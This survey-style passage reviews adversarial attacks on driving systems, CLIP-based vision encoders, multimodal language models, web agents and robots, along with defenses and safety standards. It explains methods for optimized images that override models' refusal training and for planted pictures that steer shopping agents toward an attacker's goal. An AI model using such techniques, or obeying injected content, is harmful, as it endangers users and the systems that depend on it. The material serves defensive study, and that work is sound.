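Engineers have opposing intuitions about whether modular or end-to-end systems are safer. In a modular system, a tracker or a rule can stop an error before it reaches the brakes, and an engineer can see where the error came from. But each module can also pass its mistakes to the next, which didn't encounter them in training. An end-to-end system is trained as a whole, so later parts can adapt to the weaknesses of earlier ones. However, its parts exchange lists of numbers that nobody can interpret, and a small change in the camera image may have a large effect on the steering.

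*Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, a University of Waterloo thesis, tested attacks on two networks that keep a simulated car in its lane. The first marks the lane, and the second predicts the steering angle from both the camera image and the marked lane. Attacks on the steering network quickly made the car fail. Attacks on the lane network needed much larger changes to do comparable damage. Random noise of the same size as the attacks hardly affected the steering.

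A likely reason is that a lane mask holds far less information than a photograph, so less of the attack gets through. But the steering network also receives the photograph directly, so an attacker can bypass the lane network and the protection its mask provides. Adversarial training of the steering network alone made the car consistently safer, so engineers who know which module fails first may not have to retrain the whole system. This is an advantage of modular design, though the thesis shows it for only two modules and one task.

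*End-to-end driving with damaged camera images.* *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA driving simulator. Their other sensors were intact, and the attacker had no access to the models. One attack blurs the camera image, as sound waves can by disturbing the camera's stabilizer. Another adds colored strips to imitate electromagnetic interference. The third adds a faint pattern meant to create ghost objects.

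The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offense, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. These are the scores under blur, with 20 frames a second:

| Frames blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
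| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Blurring fewer than two frames a second made Transfuser drive dangerously. A tracker would normally compensate for a single bad frame, so this result suggests that Transfuser had not learned to do the same. Interfuser, the other end-to-end system, did better under most of the attacks. Sahu and colleagues credit its safety controller, an extra module that restricts the car's actions after the network has made its predictions. The controller also made the car so cautious that it ran out of time on an ordinary drive, after three quarters of the route.

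The evidence is limited, however. All the drives used one 1,130-meter route, and many scores exactly match what a single drive with one or two offenses would give, so each setting probably had just one run. That would explain some odd results. Under the strongest interference, Transfuser scored 0.3 when the attack hit every frame but 100 when it hit every fourth, and Interfuser sometimes scored higher with an attack than without one. The large drops under constant blur are convincing, but the smaller differences aren't.

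Sahu and colleagues also built a detector for such attacks. It checks whether three cameras with overlapping views agree with each other and with the previous frame. It classified every test image correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds per image. But it had been trained on the same three attacks used in the test, and nobody tested it against attacks designed to evade it. They argue that such an attack would require sound or radio signals too precise to be practical. That may be true for the two attacks that use those signals, but the argument doesn't cover the third, which changes pixel values directly.

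*Adversarial training between the modules.* Some end-to-end systems still have recognizable modules inside. UniAD, for instance, has parts for tracking, mapping, predicting motion, predicting which space will be occupied, and planning, all trained together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, used this structure to extend adversarial training. Each training step works as follows:

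1. Add a small change to the camera images and to the data that pass between modules, at five points in all.
2. Adjust all five changes together to raise the total loss of the whole system, rather than the loss of the nearest module.
3. Update the parameters to reduce that loss.
4. Every 100 batches, change the weight of each module's loss so that no module improves at the expense of the others.

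They measured how far the planned path was from the one a human driver took, averaged over the next three seconds, and adapted AutoAttack to driving for the test:

| System and training | Error without attack | Error under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD, ordinary | 1.08 m | 2.55 m |
| UniAD, adversarial, images only | 1.46 m | 2.31 m |
| UniAD, module-wise | 1.28 m | 1.78 m |
| VAD, ordinary | 0.73 m | 1.35 m |
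| VAD, adversarial, images only | 1.26 m | 1.42 m |
| VAD, module-wise | 1.08 m | 1.24 m |

For UniAD, the module-wise method is clearly better than training on altered images alone. It is a poor choice for VAD, a similar system with less distinct modules, because it adds 35 centimeters of error in normal driving and removes only 11 under attack. It therefore lowers VAD's average error only if the car is under attack more than three quarters of the time. Some of VAD's other results look suspicious. Under one of the standard attacks, the trained system's error was 0.89 meters, lower than without any attack, so that attack isn't a strong test of the system.

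Zhang and colleagues also varied which of the five points received changes during training. Changing only the connection from tracking to motion prediction helped more than changing any other single point, and leaving that connection out did the most harm. This fits the tracker hijacking described earlier, in which a small error in position leads to a false estimate of where a car is going. In a modular system, engineers would at least have a list of objects to check at this interface.

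The training cut UniAD's error by 3.49 meters, or 58 percent, against an attacker who could also alter the data between modules and aimed the whole attack at the final plan. The remaining error of about 2.5 meters is enough to put a car in the next lane. This is a worst case rather than a likely one, because the attacker would need access to the car's computer.

The closed-loop results add little. In CARLA, one fixed pattern lowered UniAD's driving score only from 39.4 to 37.9, and training brought it back to 38.9. VAD's score fell from 37.7 to 25.6, but the paper gives its score after training as 35.4 in one place and 26.9 in another, so it is unclear whether VAD recovered almost fully or hardly at all.

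None of these studies compares modular and end-to-end driving fairly. The stop-sign simulations used only a modular system, and Sahu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used only end-to-end ones. Comparing results across the studies doesn't help either, because a sticker on one sign and a blur over every camera are very different attacks. A fair test would give both designs the same sensors, training data and routes, start from similar scores without an attack, and let the attacker optimize separately against each. It would also need many more runs than one or ten. An easier first step would be to run Interfuser with its safety controller switched off, which would show how much of its robustness comes from that module.

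## 2023 onward: Vision encoders inside language models, agents and robots

In 2021, a handwritten note could fool CLIP, a vision model from OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes CLIP misclassifying an apple as an iPod because the picture included a note with the word "iPod". Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) investigated such typographic attacks in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* at the suggestion of Alec Radford, who had developed CLIP and noticed that it was learning to read.

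The weakness matters beyond CLIP because many other products contain CLIP. Developers who want a language model to handle images often take a public encoder, leave its parameters unchanged and train only the parts that connect it to the language model. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, for example, combine the same CLIP encoder with different language models (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *Robust CLIP*). Anyone can download this encoder, so an attacker can get the parameters of one module in each of these products even if the developer keeps the rest secret.

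### Why CLIP reads the note

CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images (φ) and one for text (ψ). OpenAI trained them on 400 million pictures with captions, so that the vector for a picture points in nearly the same direction as the vector for its caption. To classify an image x, software writes a phrase tₖ for each possible label, such as "a photo of an apple", and picks the phrase whose vector is closest in direction:

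label = argmax over k: cos( φ(x), ψ(tₖ) )

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but suppose they have only two, with (1, 0) for the phrase "apple" and (0, 1) for "iPod". A photograph of an apple gives (4, 1), which has a cosine of 0.97 with "apple" and 0.24 with "iPod". If the note adds 4 to the second entry, the vector becomes (4, 5), and the cosines become 0.62 and 0.78. CLIP now labels the photograph "iPod", although the entry for "apple" is still 4.

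In CLIP, pictures of a thing and of its written name activate some of the same neurons. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes one neuron that responds to a spider, to the word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so adding dollar signs to a photo of a dog can make CLIP label it "piggy bank". Unlike an adversarial patch, this attack requires no computation and no access to the model.

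*SCAM* (2025) measured the effect with 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word. Each of 99 encoders had to choose between the object and the word. Accuracy fell by 26 points on average compared with the same photographs with the word covered up. The study also tested complete products. All the LLaVA models in this table use the encoder in the first row:

| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
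|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder alone | 99% | 34% |
| LLaVA with Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 98% | 40% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion | 98% | 58% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 99% | 58% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% |

Random guessing would give 50 percent, so the encoder alone usually picks the word over the object. The largest LLaVA model recovers most of the lost accuracy with the same encoder, which is good evidence that a later module can correct this error. The language model can do this because it receives a separate vector for each small block of the image, and the blocks that show the apple still look like an apple. Model size doesn't fully explain the recovery, since the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions did equally well and a 90-billion-parameter Llama model reached only 71 percent.

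An encoder that isn't part of the product can also pass on its weakness if it is used to select training data. Two encoders of the same design scored 89 and 71 percent on the photographs with visible words. Both were trained on pictures from the same collection, but the second was trained only on those that an OpenAI CLIP model had selected as best matching their captions. CLIP probably scores pictures higher when their captions are written in them, so training on its selection would make the next model recognize written words too.

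### One altered image, many products

An attacker who can change pixels can mislead a vision encoder without adding visible text. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) slightly alter an image or sound so that the encoder gives it a vector close to that of any text, image or sound the attacker chooses. The attacker doesn't need to know what later modules will do with the vector. Attacks on two shared encoders, ImageBind and AudioCLIP, misled programs that generate images, write text, classify images and search for sounds.

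*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense that passes the input through a generative model several times and combines the results. The defense lowered the attack's success on ImageBind to nearly zero. Earlier defenses that cleaned an image before classification, such as PixelDefend, also did well until someone designed an attack against them.

If the attacker only wants to ruin the answer, the objective is even simpler. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, push the encoder's output away from its original direction:

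maximize over δ: −cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f(x) stands for the vectors of all the image blocks. CLIP also produces one vector that summarizes the whole image, which earlier attacks had targeted. Language models mostly use the block vectors, so attacking these directly did much more damage.

The attack lowered the average caption score of three models from 104.8 to 5.8 with a budget of 4 out of 255. This score, CIDEr, measures how closely a caption resembles human-written captions of the same picture, and it can exceed 100. Accuracy on a set of questions about everyday photographs fell less, from 66 to 36 percent. Mei and colleagues found that the models attend more to the user's text when answering questions than when writing captions. A model can also get a yes-or-no question right without using the picture.

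The layer connecting the vision encoder to the language model offers little protection. If it multiplies its input by a matrix whose smallest singular value is σ, a change of size Δ in the encoder's output has size at least σ·Δ when it reaches the language model. With σ = 0.2 and a change of size 50, the language model receives a change of size at least 10. The proof covers only linear layers, and it doesn't show whether the answer will be wrong.

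Schlarmann and colleagues tested whether an image altered to attack one model also works against another. Photographs altered to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions lowered LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 25.5, and photographs altered to attack LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's from 79.7 to 8.3. The two models have different language models and connecting layers, so the vision encoder they share is the obvious cause.

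The attacker may not even need the right encoder. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed a single faint pattern, with a budget of 12 out of 255, that works on almost any picture. They used 64 public encoders, and each optimization step runs as follows:

1. Add the current pattern to a batch of photographs.
2. Choose 16 of the encoders, favoring those that the pattern has fooled least so far and those that earlier steps have rarely used.
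3. Change the pattern so that the chosen encoders' vectors for the photographs turn further away from the originals, and keep it within the budget.

On nine other encoders, the pattern removed 76 percent of the classification accuracy on average, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method. It also lowered the caption scores of four complete vision-language models not used in the optimization, by 29 percent for MiniGPT-4, 30 for LLaVA, 53 for OpenFlamingo and 64 for BLIP2. With only 16 encoders to choose from, the losses were 21 to 45 percent. Every new public encoder therefore gives attackers another model to optimize against, which helps them attack even products that don't use it.

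### Images that change what a language model writes

An attacker who has the parameters of the whole model can aim for a particular sentence z. The attack follows the gradient from the language model back through the encoder to the pixels, and raises the probability of that sentence:

maximize over δ: log p( z | x + δ, user's question ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This method suits pixels better than words because an attacker can change a pixel value slightly in the direction of the gradient, but can only change a word by replacing it with another.

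In 2023, Qi and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues used altered images to make models answer harmful requests they had been trained to refuse. In the first study, described in *When Images Fool AI Models* in Communications of the ACM, the researchers optimized a picture of a panda to make a model insult a few groups of people, but the picture also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests on other subjects. Ashwinee Panda, a co-author of the study, said that the features from the vision encoder somehow override the language model's safety training. This is probably because that training uses mostly text, while the encoder can produce vectors that no typed sentence would.

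Schlarmann and colleagues ran this attack on LLaVA with 40 harmful requests. The model complied with 12 of them when the image was unaltered, 24 at a budget of 16 out of 255 and 36 at a budget of 64. The larger budget allows clearly visible changes, but changes need to be invisible only when the user is the victim rather than the attacker, for example when someone plants an image on a website for other people's assistants to read.

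A simpler method is to write the request in a picture, without optimizing any pixels. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested 1,000 prompts on four models. Pictures succeeded less often than typed text on GPT-4o (8 percent versus 36 percent) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (22 percent versus 47 percent). The two methods worked about equally well on Mistral-Large-3 and a small Qwen model. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 now have stronger successors.

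### Following an attack through a web agent

An agent acts on what it reads, so a wrong caption can lead to a wrong purchase. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, built 200 tasks in a test environment with a classified-ads site, a shop and a forum. In each task, a user gives the agent an ordinary request, and the attacker is another user of the site, such as a seller. The attacker can't change the agent, the page design or other people's listings. In the image attacks, the attacker can change only one picture of their own, which covers less than 5 percent of the page, and can shift each pixel value by at most 16 out of 256.

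Some attacks are meant to make the agent get a fact about an item wrong, such as its color or price. Others are meant to make it take an action, such as adding the item to the cart or posting a comment. The researchers chose requests that their best agent could complete without an attack, and started each test on the page with the altered picture. The results therefore measure how often an agent fails once it encounters the picture, but don't measure its chance of encountering one.

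Many such agents include a captioner, a small open model that describes each picture in words for the main model that decides what to do. An attacker with the captioner's parameters can make it write almost anything. In one case, it described a jet ski in a driveway and added that the jet ski was the cheapest item on the page, regardless of the listed price. Under this attack, the agent based on GPT-4V pursued the attacker's goal in 67 percent of tasks, and the one based on the newer GPT-4o did so in 31 percent.

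Without an open captioner, the attacker has to rely on transfer. Wu and colleagues optimized the picture on four CLIP encoders together, then used it against GPT-4o:

| How the picture reaches the decision | Captions that carry the attacker's goal | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Open captioner, attacked directly | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o writes the captions, attacked by transfer | 38% | 19% |
| Screenshot only, attacked by transfer | – | 10% |

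Developers add a captioner to improve the agent's performance, but here the attacker's success was also three times as high with the captioner as with the screenshot alone. The two rows use different attacks, so the comparison shows how much an open module can help an attacker but doesn't isolate the effect of captions.

To find out where an attack gets stopped, Wu and colleagues draw the agent as a graph. Each module is a node, and each output that passes from one module to another is an edge. The weight of an edge e is

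λ(e) = E_{c∼pₑ} [ AdvIn(c) ]

where c is an output on that edge and pₑ is the distribution of such outputs under attack. AdvIn(c) is 1 if c would lead to the attacker's goal provided that every later module followed it perfectly, and 0 otherwise. The weight is therefore the highest success rate that the attack could still reach from that point if nobody attacked the later modules.

In the paper's example, 80 percent of the captions direct the main model toward the attacker's goal, so the edge after the captioner has a weight of 0.8. The main model follows such captions half the time, so the next edge, which carries its actions, has a weight of 0.4. No later module can raise the success rate above 40 percent unless the attacker also reaches that module. A drop in weight across a module means the module stops some of the attacks that reach it. In the real test with the open captioner, the weight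 fell from 0.92 to 0.31, so GPT-4o stopped about two thirds of the attacks that reached it.

### When the checking module gets the same picture

Wu and colleagues then added a module to check the agent's work. In one design, an evaluator reviews the whole attempt. If it rejects the attempt, it writes a comment on what went wrong, and the agent tries once more. In another, the main model proposes several actions at each step and a value function scores them. The researchers gave each module either clean captions or captions from the attacked captioner:

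| Added module | No added module | Only main model attacked | Both attacked | Only added module attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 31% | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Value function | 31% | 26% | 38% | 8% |

With clean captions, the evaluator stopped some of the attacks, and their success rate fell from 31 to 25 percent of tasks. In 18 percent of tasks, the evaluator accepted a first attempt that served the attacker, and in another 7 percent the attack succeeded on the second try. The paper's introduction gives the relative reduction as 23 percent, but these figures give 19 percent.

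When the evaluator also received the attacked captions, it accepted such attempts in 21 percent of tasks. It also rejected some good attempts and wrote comments that steered the agent toward the attacker's goal. Second attempts then added 15 points instead of 7. Compared with the agent without a checking module, the attacked evaluator raised the attack's success rate by 16 percent, and the attacked value function raised it by 23 percent. Five points are only ten of the 200 tasks, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain, but both modules changed the result in the same directions.

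The last column shows that an attack on the checking module alone succeeded in 8 percent of tasks, even when the main model had clean captions. A check helped only when it used information that the attacker could not reach, just as a second sensor helps only if the same object doesn't fool both.

Two other defenses did little for the agent with the open captioner. Instructions to trust the pictures over the text made no difference, and having GPT-4o rephrase untrusted text lowered the attacker's success only from 31 to 27.5 percent. A third defense, in which GPT-4o describes every picture itself and overrules captions that disagree, lowered it to nearly zero. This requires many more calls to the model, since 70 percent of the pages had more than ten pictures. It also gives the attacker a reason to attack GPT-4o's own captions. The transfer attack corrupted 38 percent of those captions, so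 the graph shows, without a new experiment, that it could succeed in at most 38 percent of tasks.

The method's main practical advantage is that it reuses measurements. But the weights reflect only attacks someone has tried, and a better attack on any module would raise them.

### Replacing the encoder

If many products share a weak encoder, a stronger one could protect them all. Ordinary adversarial training would change the encoder's output so much that the language model could no longer use it properly. Schlarmann and colleagues avoid this by training a copy of CLIP to imitate the original:

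minimize over φ: the average over images x of max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε: ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂²

Here φ₀ is the original encoder and φ is the new one. For each photograph x, the inner step searches for the altered version z whose vector under φ is furthest from the vector φ₀ gives x. The outer step reduces that distance. If the distance became zero, φ would give every slightly altered photograph the same vector that φ₀ gave the clean version, so the language model would receive the same input for both.

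In practice some distance remains, but a small one does limited harm. If the original vector has a length of 10 and the new one differs from it by 0.5, its cosine similarity with the vector for any phrase changes by at most 0.1. The method, called FARE, needs no labels and doesn't require retraining the language model or the connecting layer. It takes two passes through ImageNet, which requires about 0.2 percent of the computation used to train CLIP.

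The researchers put the new encoders into LLaVA and tried to force six specific sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, with 25 photographs each. TeCoA is an earlier method that trains on the names of the ImageNet classes. The attacks in this table had a budget of 4 out of 255:

| Encoder (training budget) | Caption score, clean | Caption score, attacked | Forced sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 100% |
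| TeCoA (4) | 88.3 | 35.3 | 0% |
| FARE (2) | 109.9 | 31.0 | 2% |
| FARE (4) | 102.4 | 40.9 | 0% |

The attacker could no longer make the model produce a chosen sentence, even with 10,000 optimization steps per image. Zero successes in 150 attempts is strong evidence of this, although the true success rate could still be about 2 percent. The attacker could still make the description much less accurate, since the best score under attack is well under half the clean score.

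The replacement also lowers performance on images that haven't been attacked. With the stronger FARE encoder, LLaVA lost 11 percent of its caption score and more often reported objects that weren't in the picture. When CLIP classified images by itself, average accuracy on 13 datasets fell from 73 to 61 percent. Developers can choose the version trained against smaller image changes, which keeps more of the original quality, but attackers can still force the model to output their chosen sentence in a few cases. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) aims to reduce these losses by using detailed text to guide the training, a method it calls quality text-guided adversarial fine-tuning.

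The new encoder also helped against harmful requests. At a budget of 16 out of 255, it reduced the number LLaVA complied with from 24 of the 40 to 15. At a budget of 64, LLaVA still complied with 23, and Schlarmann and colleagues warn that stronger attacks may do better. Huang and colleagues report that adversarial training doesn't protect CLIP encoders against patches or changes measured by the L2 norm. The new encoder is also unlikely to help against a handwritten note, because FARE trains it to copy the old encoder's output, including its response to text in images.

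Publishing a robust encoder also helps attackers. Mei and colleagues computed altered images on the original CLIP and on the robust FARE, then tested both sets on MiniGPT-4, which uses a different encoder. The images made on CLIP lowered MiniGPT-4's caption score from 96.7 to 55.2, and those made on FARE lowered it to 8.9. To fool a robust encoder, an attack has to change the picture's apparent content, and such changes transfer to other encoders better than the fragile patterns that are enough to fool CLIP. Developers who keep an ordinary encoder may therefore be worse off once a robust one is published, although those who switch to it are safer.

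### Robots that pick up the wrong thing

A household robot can use CLIP to find an object its owner names. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested an attack on such a robot in a simulated home, using a sticker with the object's name on it. If the owner asks for a cup, the attacker places a sticker with the word "cup" on a surface the robot will pass before it reaches the real cup.

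The robot's detector outlines each object, and CLIP compares the outlined part of the picture with the request. The robot treats an object as the target if the cosine similarity is at least 0.28. Wrong objects normally scored 0.17 to 0.25, and the right one scored 0.28 to 0.30. The sticker scored in the same range as the real object, so no threshold could exclude the sticker and keep the object.

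The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 runs. In 37 of these it took the sticker, and in the other three it took a knife that partly hid the sticker. The robot keeps a three-dimensional map of the home with a label for each location. It never rechecks a label, so a single false reading was enough to mislead it, as with cars that remember traffic signs. In several runs it saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for a few seconds and then came back for it.

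These numbers are better evidence of what happens after CLIP makes the mistake than of how common the problem is. The standard version of this robot uses a detector that doesn't read text, and Iranmanesh and Liu added the CLIP step to represent other robots that depend on such encoders. They also had to exclude 1,140 of the 1,199 available runs because the robot failed before or while carrying the object, even without a sticker.

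Vision-language-action models replace this chain with one network that outputs the robot's movements. Iranmanesh and Liu's review of earlier work lists attacks that stop such robots from responding and others that use specially colored objects to make them fail in up to 96.7 percent of attempts. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patterned ball that an attacker places in the robot's workspace. Using only the model's outputs, the attacker designs the pattern to make the arm stray from its normal path and fail the task.

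Robot developers often start from a public model and train it further for their own task, which creates the same problem as sharing CLIP. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) explains that an attacker can optimize a patch on the public model and use it against models trained from it, without knowing their tasks or new parameters. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, report patches that also work across different models and camera angles, including in tests with physical robots. Their method draws the model's attention away from the words of the request and toward the patch.

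Alex Robey of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies language models that control robots and cars, told Communications of the ACM that the complete system is much more vulnerable than the model by itself. The LLaVA results with sticky notes showed the opposite, because the larger language model corrected its encoder's errors. The difference may depend on what the later module has learned. A language model has seen many pictures with misleading text, but training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it which robot arm movements are dangerous.

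The study of patches on public robot models also suggests how the patches work. In the encoder's output, the patch looks like part of a robot, so the model may act as if its arm were where the patch is. The proposed defense checks the picture against the robot's own measurements of its position, which a printed patch can't change. The web agent's evaluator lacked such independent information when it received the attacked captions. The defense would probably miss a sticker with the word "cup" on it, because the sticker doesn't look like part of a robot.

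## 2024 onward: Standards and design rules

Five official texts at least partly cover these attacks, but none sets a minimum accuracy under attack. The EU AI Act and UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity are binding where they apply. NIST's taxonomy of attacks and two safety standards, ISO/PAS 8800 and ANSI/UL 4600, are voluntary.

| Text | What it covers | Test or threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | The AI system as a whole; it defines adversarial examples as attacks on the model | Neither |
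| NIST taxonomy | Mainly the model | Neither |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in vehicles, starting from the safety of the whole vehicle | Requires evidence, sets no general threshold |
| ANSI/UL 4600 | The whole vehicle | Requires evidence, sets no general threshold |
| UN Regulation 155 | The whole vehicle, its parts and their interactions | Requires tests, sets no pass mark |

### What the EU AI Act requires

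Article 15 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names adversarial examples and requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to them. Makers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 doesn't require them to include its accuracy under attack.

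The text doesn't mention interfaces between modules. It allows makers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", but this appears in the paragraph on errors and faults, not the one on attackers. The same split makes it unclear what future benchmarks will cover, because the Commission has to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, while adversarial examples come under cybersecurity. In machine-learning research, "robustness" covers both attacks and ordinary changes in the data. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and try to match the legal terms to the technical ones.

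As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) applies it from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including some biometric systems, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The law firm Cooley gives the original dates as August 2026 and August 2027, and explains that the technical standards makers need to show compliance weren't ready.

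Systems already on sale when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company could therefore keep buying a face-recognition system for years after its first sale in November 2027, while attacks on it improve.

Article 15 won't apply directly to cars even in 2028, because only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in the part of its annex that lists the vehicle approval laws (points 18 and 19 in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The Act instead amends the vehicle law. Under the amendment reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account whenever it writes detailed rules on AI safety components in vehicles. This duty has applied since July 27, 2026, but the Commission doesn't have to write any such rules.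 It does have to write them for machinery, which includes many robots, and those rules should apply by August 2028.

### Vehicle rules and voluntary standards

UN Regulation 155 already matters more for cars, at least in the countries that apply it, which don't include the United States. Its current text, *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), requires manufacturers to assess the risks to a vehicle's "individual elements" and "their interactions". None of the other texts comes closer to requiring a threat model for interfaces. Manufacturers must also carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" before approval, and the authority then tests a sample of the security measures. The regulation sets no performance thresholds, but authorities must tell each other what minimum performance they accept, so there may be thresholds in practice.

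The regulation never mentions cameras or adversarial images. The closest threat it lists is tampering with the information a sensor collects, with the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The listed countermeasure, preventing and detecting unauthorized access, does nothing about a sticker on a public road sign. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk" and find another countermeasure if the listed one isn't enough. A careful manufacturer would therefore address stickers, but others could just work through the list. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) records that an official workshop anticipated this problem and concluded that the list should not become a checklist.

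ANSI/UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 both let the manufacturer set the numerical targets. ANSI/UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers how to derive requirements for an AI component from the vehicle's safety requirements. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues note that both standards connect model errors with system failures and emphasize the inputs that matter for safety. But they also cite Salay and others, who found that the link from system requirements to guarantees for a perception component is still missing.

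NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), gives no advice on how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the use. It lists adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the defenses that have held up, but a designer still has to work out how robust the model needs to be.

### A stop-sign function with an error budget

To get from a system requirement to the modules, a designer needs to know what an attacker can do at each interface. Gupta and Passerone offer a starting point for vehicle vision. They sort attacks by whether they target the training data, the model or the input, and by which layer of the system they affect, and they include the interfaces to planning and control. For a function that detects stop signs with a camera and checks them against a map, a short threat model might look like this:

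- Between the scene and the camera, anyone can add a sticker or shine a light.
- Between the camera and the detector, an attacker needs access to the car's hardware or software.
- Between the detector and the tracker, the attacker can't write data directly but can influence which frames the detector gets wrong.
- Between the map and the planner, the attacker has to falsify a map update.

The list requires little except engineers' time, though nobody seems to have measured how many failures such lists prevent. Its least obvious consequence, from the third line, is that the tracker can't treat the detector's errors as random.

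The next step is an error budget, which divides the failures allowed for the whole function among its modules. Suppose that the attacker may cover up to 20 percent of the sign with a printed pattern. The car travels at up to 30 miles per hour, needs 15 meters to brake, and has a camera that takes 30 frames a second. The numbers below are only an illustration:

| Part | Requirement | Allowed failures |
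|---|---|---|
| Whole function | Stop before the line at every stop sign | 1% of approaches |
| Camera and resizing | Deliver every frame on time, with the sign at least 20 pixels wide from 45 meters | 0.1% |
| Detector | Find the sign in six frames in a row before the car is 20 meters away | 0.5% |
| Tracker | List the sign after those six frames and keep it until the car has passed | 0.1% |
| Planner | Order braking by 15 meters if the tracker lists a sign or the map shows one | 0.2% |
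| Control | Stop the car within 15 meters of the order | 0.1% |
| Map | Accept only digitally signed updates | No share |

A module's share counts only the cases where it breaks its requirement after all the modules before it met theirs. If the car runs the sign, one module must have been the first to break its requirement, so the chance of failure is at most the sum of the shares, 1 percent. This limit holds even if one attack makes several modules fail, because adding the shares doesn't assume that the failures are independent. The map has no share because the car should meet the 1 percent limit even where the map is out of date.

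The detector must find the sign in about six consecutive frames because the tracker needs that many. The car takes about 56 frames to go from 45 to 20 meters away from the sign. If the detector finds the sign in 80 percent of frames and its misses are random, it will never get six consecutive detections in about 0.5 percent of approaches, which just meets the failure budget. But if an attack makes it miss every sixth frame, it will fail on every approach, even though it still finds the sign in 83 percent of frames. The second case would score higher under a requirement for average accuracy.

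Testing takes the most work. To show with 95 percent confidence that the detector fails in at most 0.5 percent of approaches, engineers need 598 approaches without a failure. They need that many for each attack, because an average over many attacks can hide one that works. The stop-sign simulations by Wang and colleagues used ten runs per setting.

### Checks and trust at the interfaces

An input check tests whether the data arriving at a module fit the module's assumptions. Between the detector and the tracker, for example, software can use the distance driven, measured from the wheels' rotation, to check that a sign grows in the image at the right rate as the car approaches. This check needs almost no computation and would catch many false detections. It wouldn't catch a sticker on a real sign, because the sign would still grow at the right rate.

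Other checks take longer. The filter that compares a camera's exposures before merging them took over three times as long as the stop-sign function has for each frame. Running it would make the function miss frames, which would violate the camera requirement that the filter is meant to protect.

Designers can also separate trusted from untrusted input by recording where each piece of data came from and limiting what untrusted data can make the system do. UN Regulation 155 lists a rule of this kind for messages, requiring the vehicle to verify the authenticity of those it receives. A painted sign has no digital signature, so the camera's reading remains untrusted however good the detector is. One workable rule is that untrusted input may make the car more cautious but never less. An unverifiable sign could then make the car slow down or stop, but couldn't raise the speed limit above the one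 on the map. The drawback is that the car ignores a real sign with a higher limit until the map is updated.

The best measurement of this method's benefit comes from web agents rather than cars. The checking modules that Wu and colleagues tested reduced successful attacks only when they received captions that the attacker couldn't influence.

### Uncertainty and fallbacks

A detector that reports only "no sign" forces the planner to accept or ignore its answer. If it also passes on how often it is wrong, the planner can weigh the answer against the map. Suppose that 95 percent of the stop signs on the map still exist. On ordinary drives, the camera misses 0.5 percent of real signs and correctly reports "no sign" at 99 percent of places without one. If the map shows a sign and the camera doesn't find it, the chance that the sign is there is

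0.95 × 0.005 / (0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 9%

If running a stop sign is 100 times as bad as stopping for no reason, the car should stop whenever the chance that there is a stop sign is above about 1 percent. So it should stop here, even though the camera is probably right.

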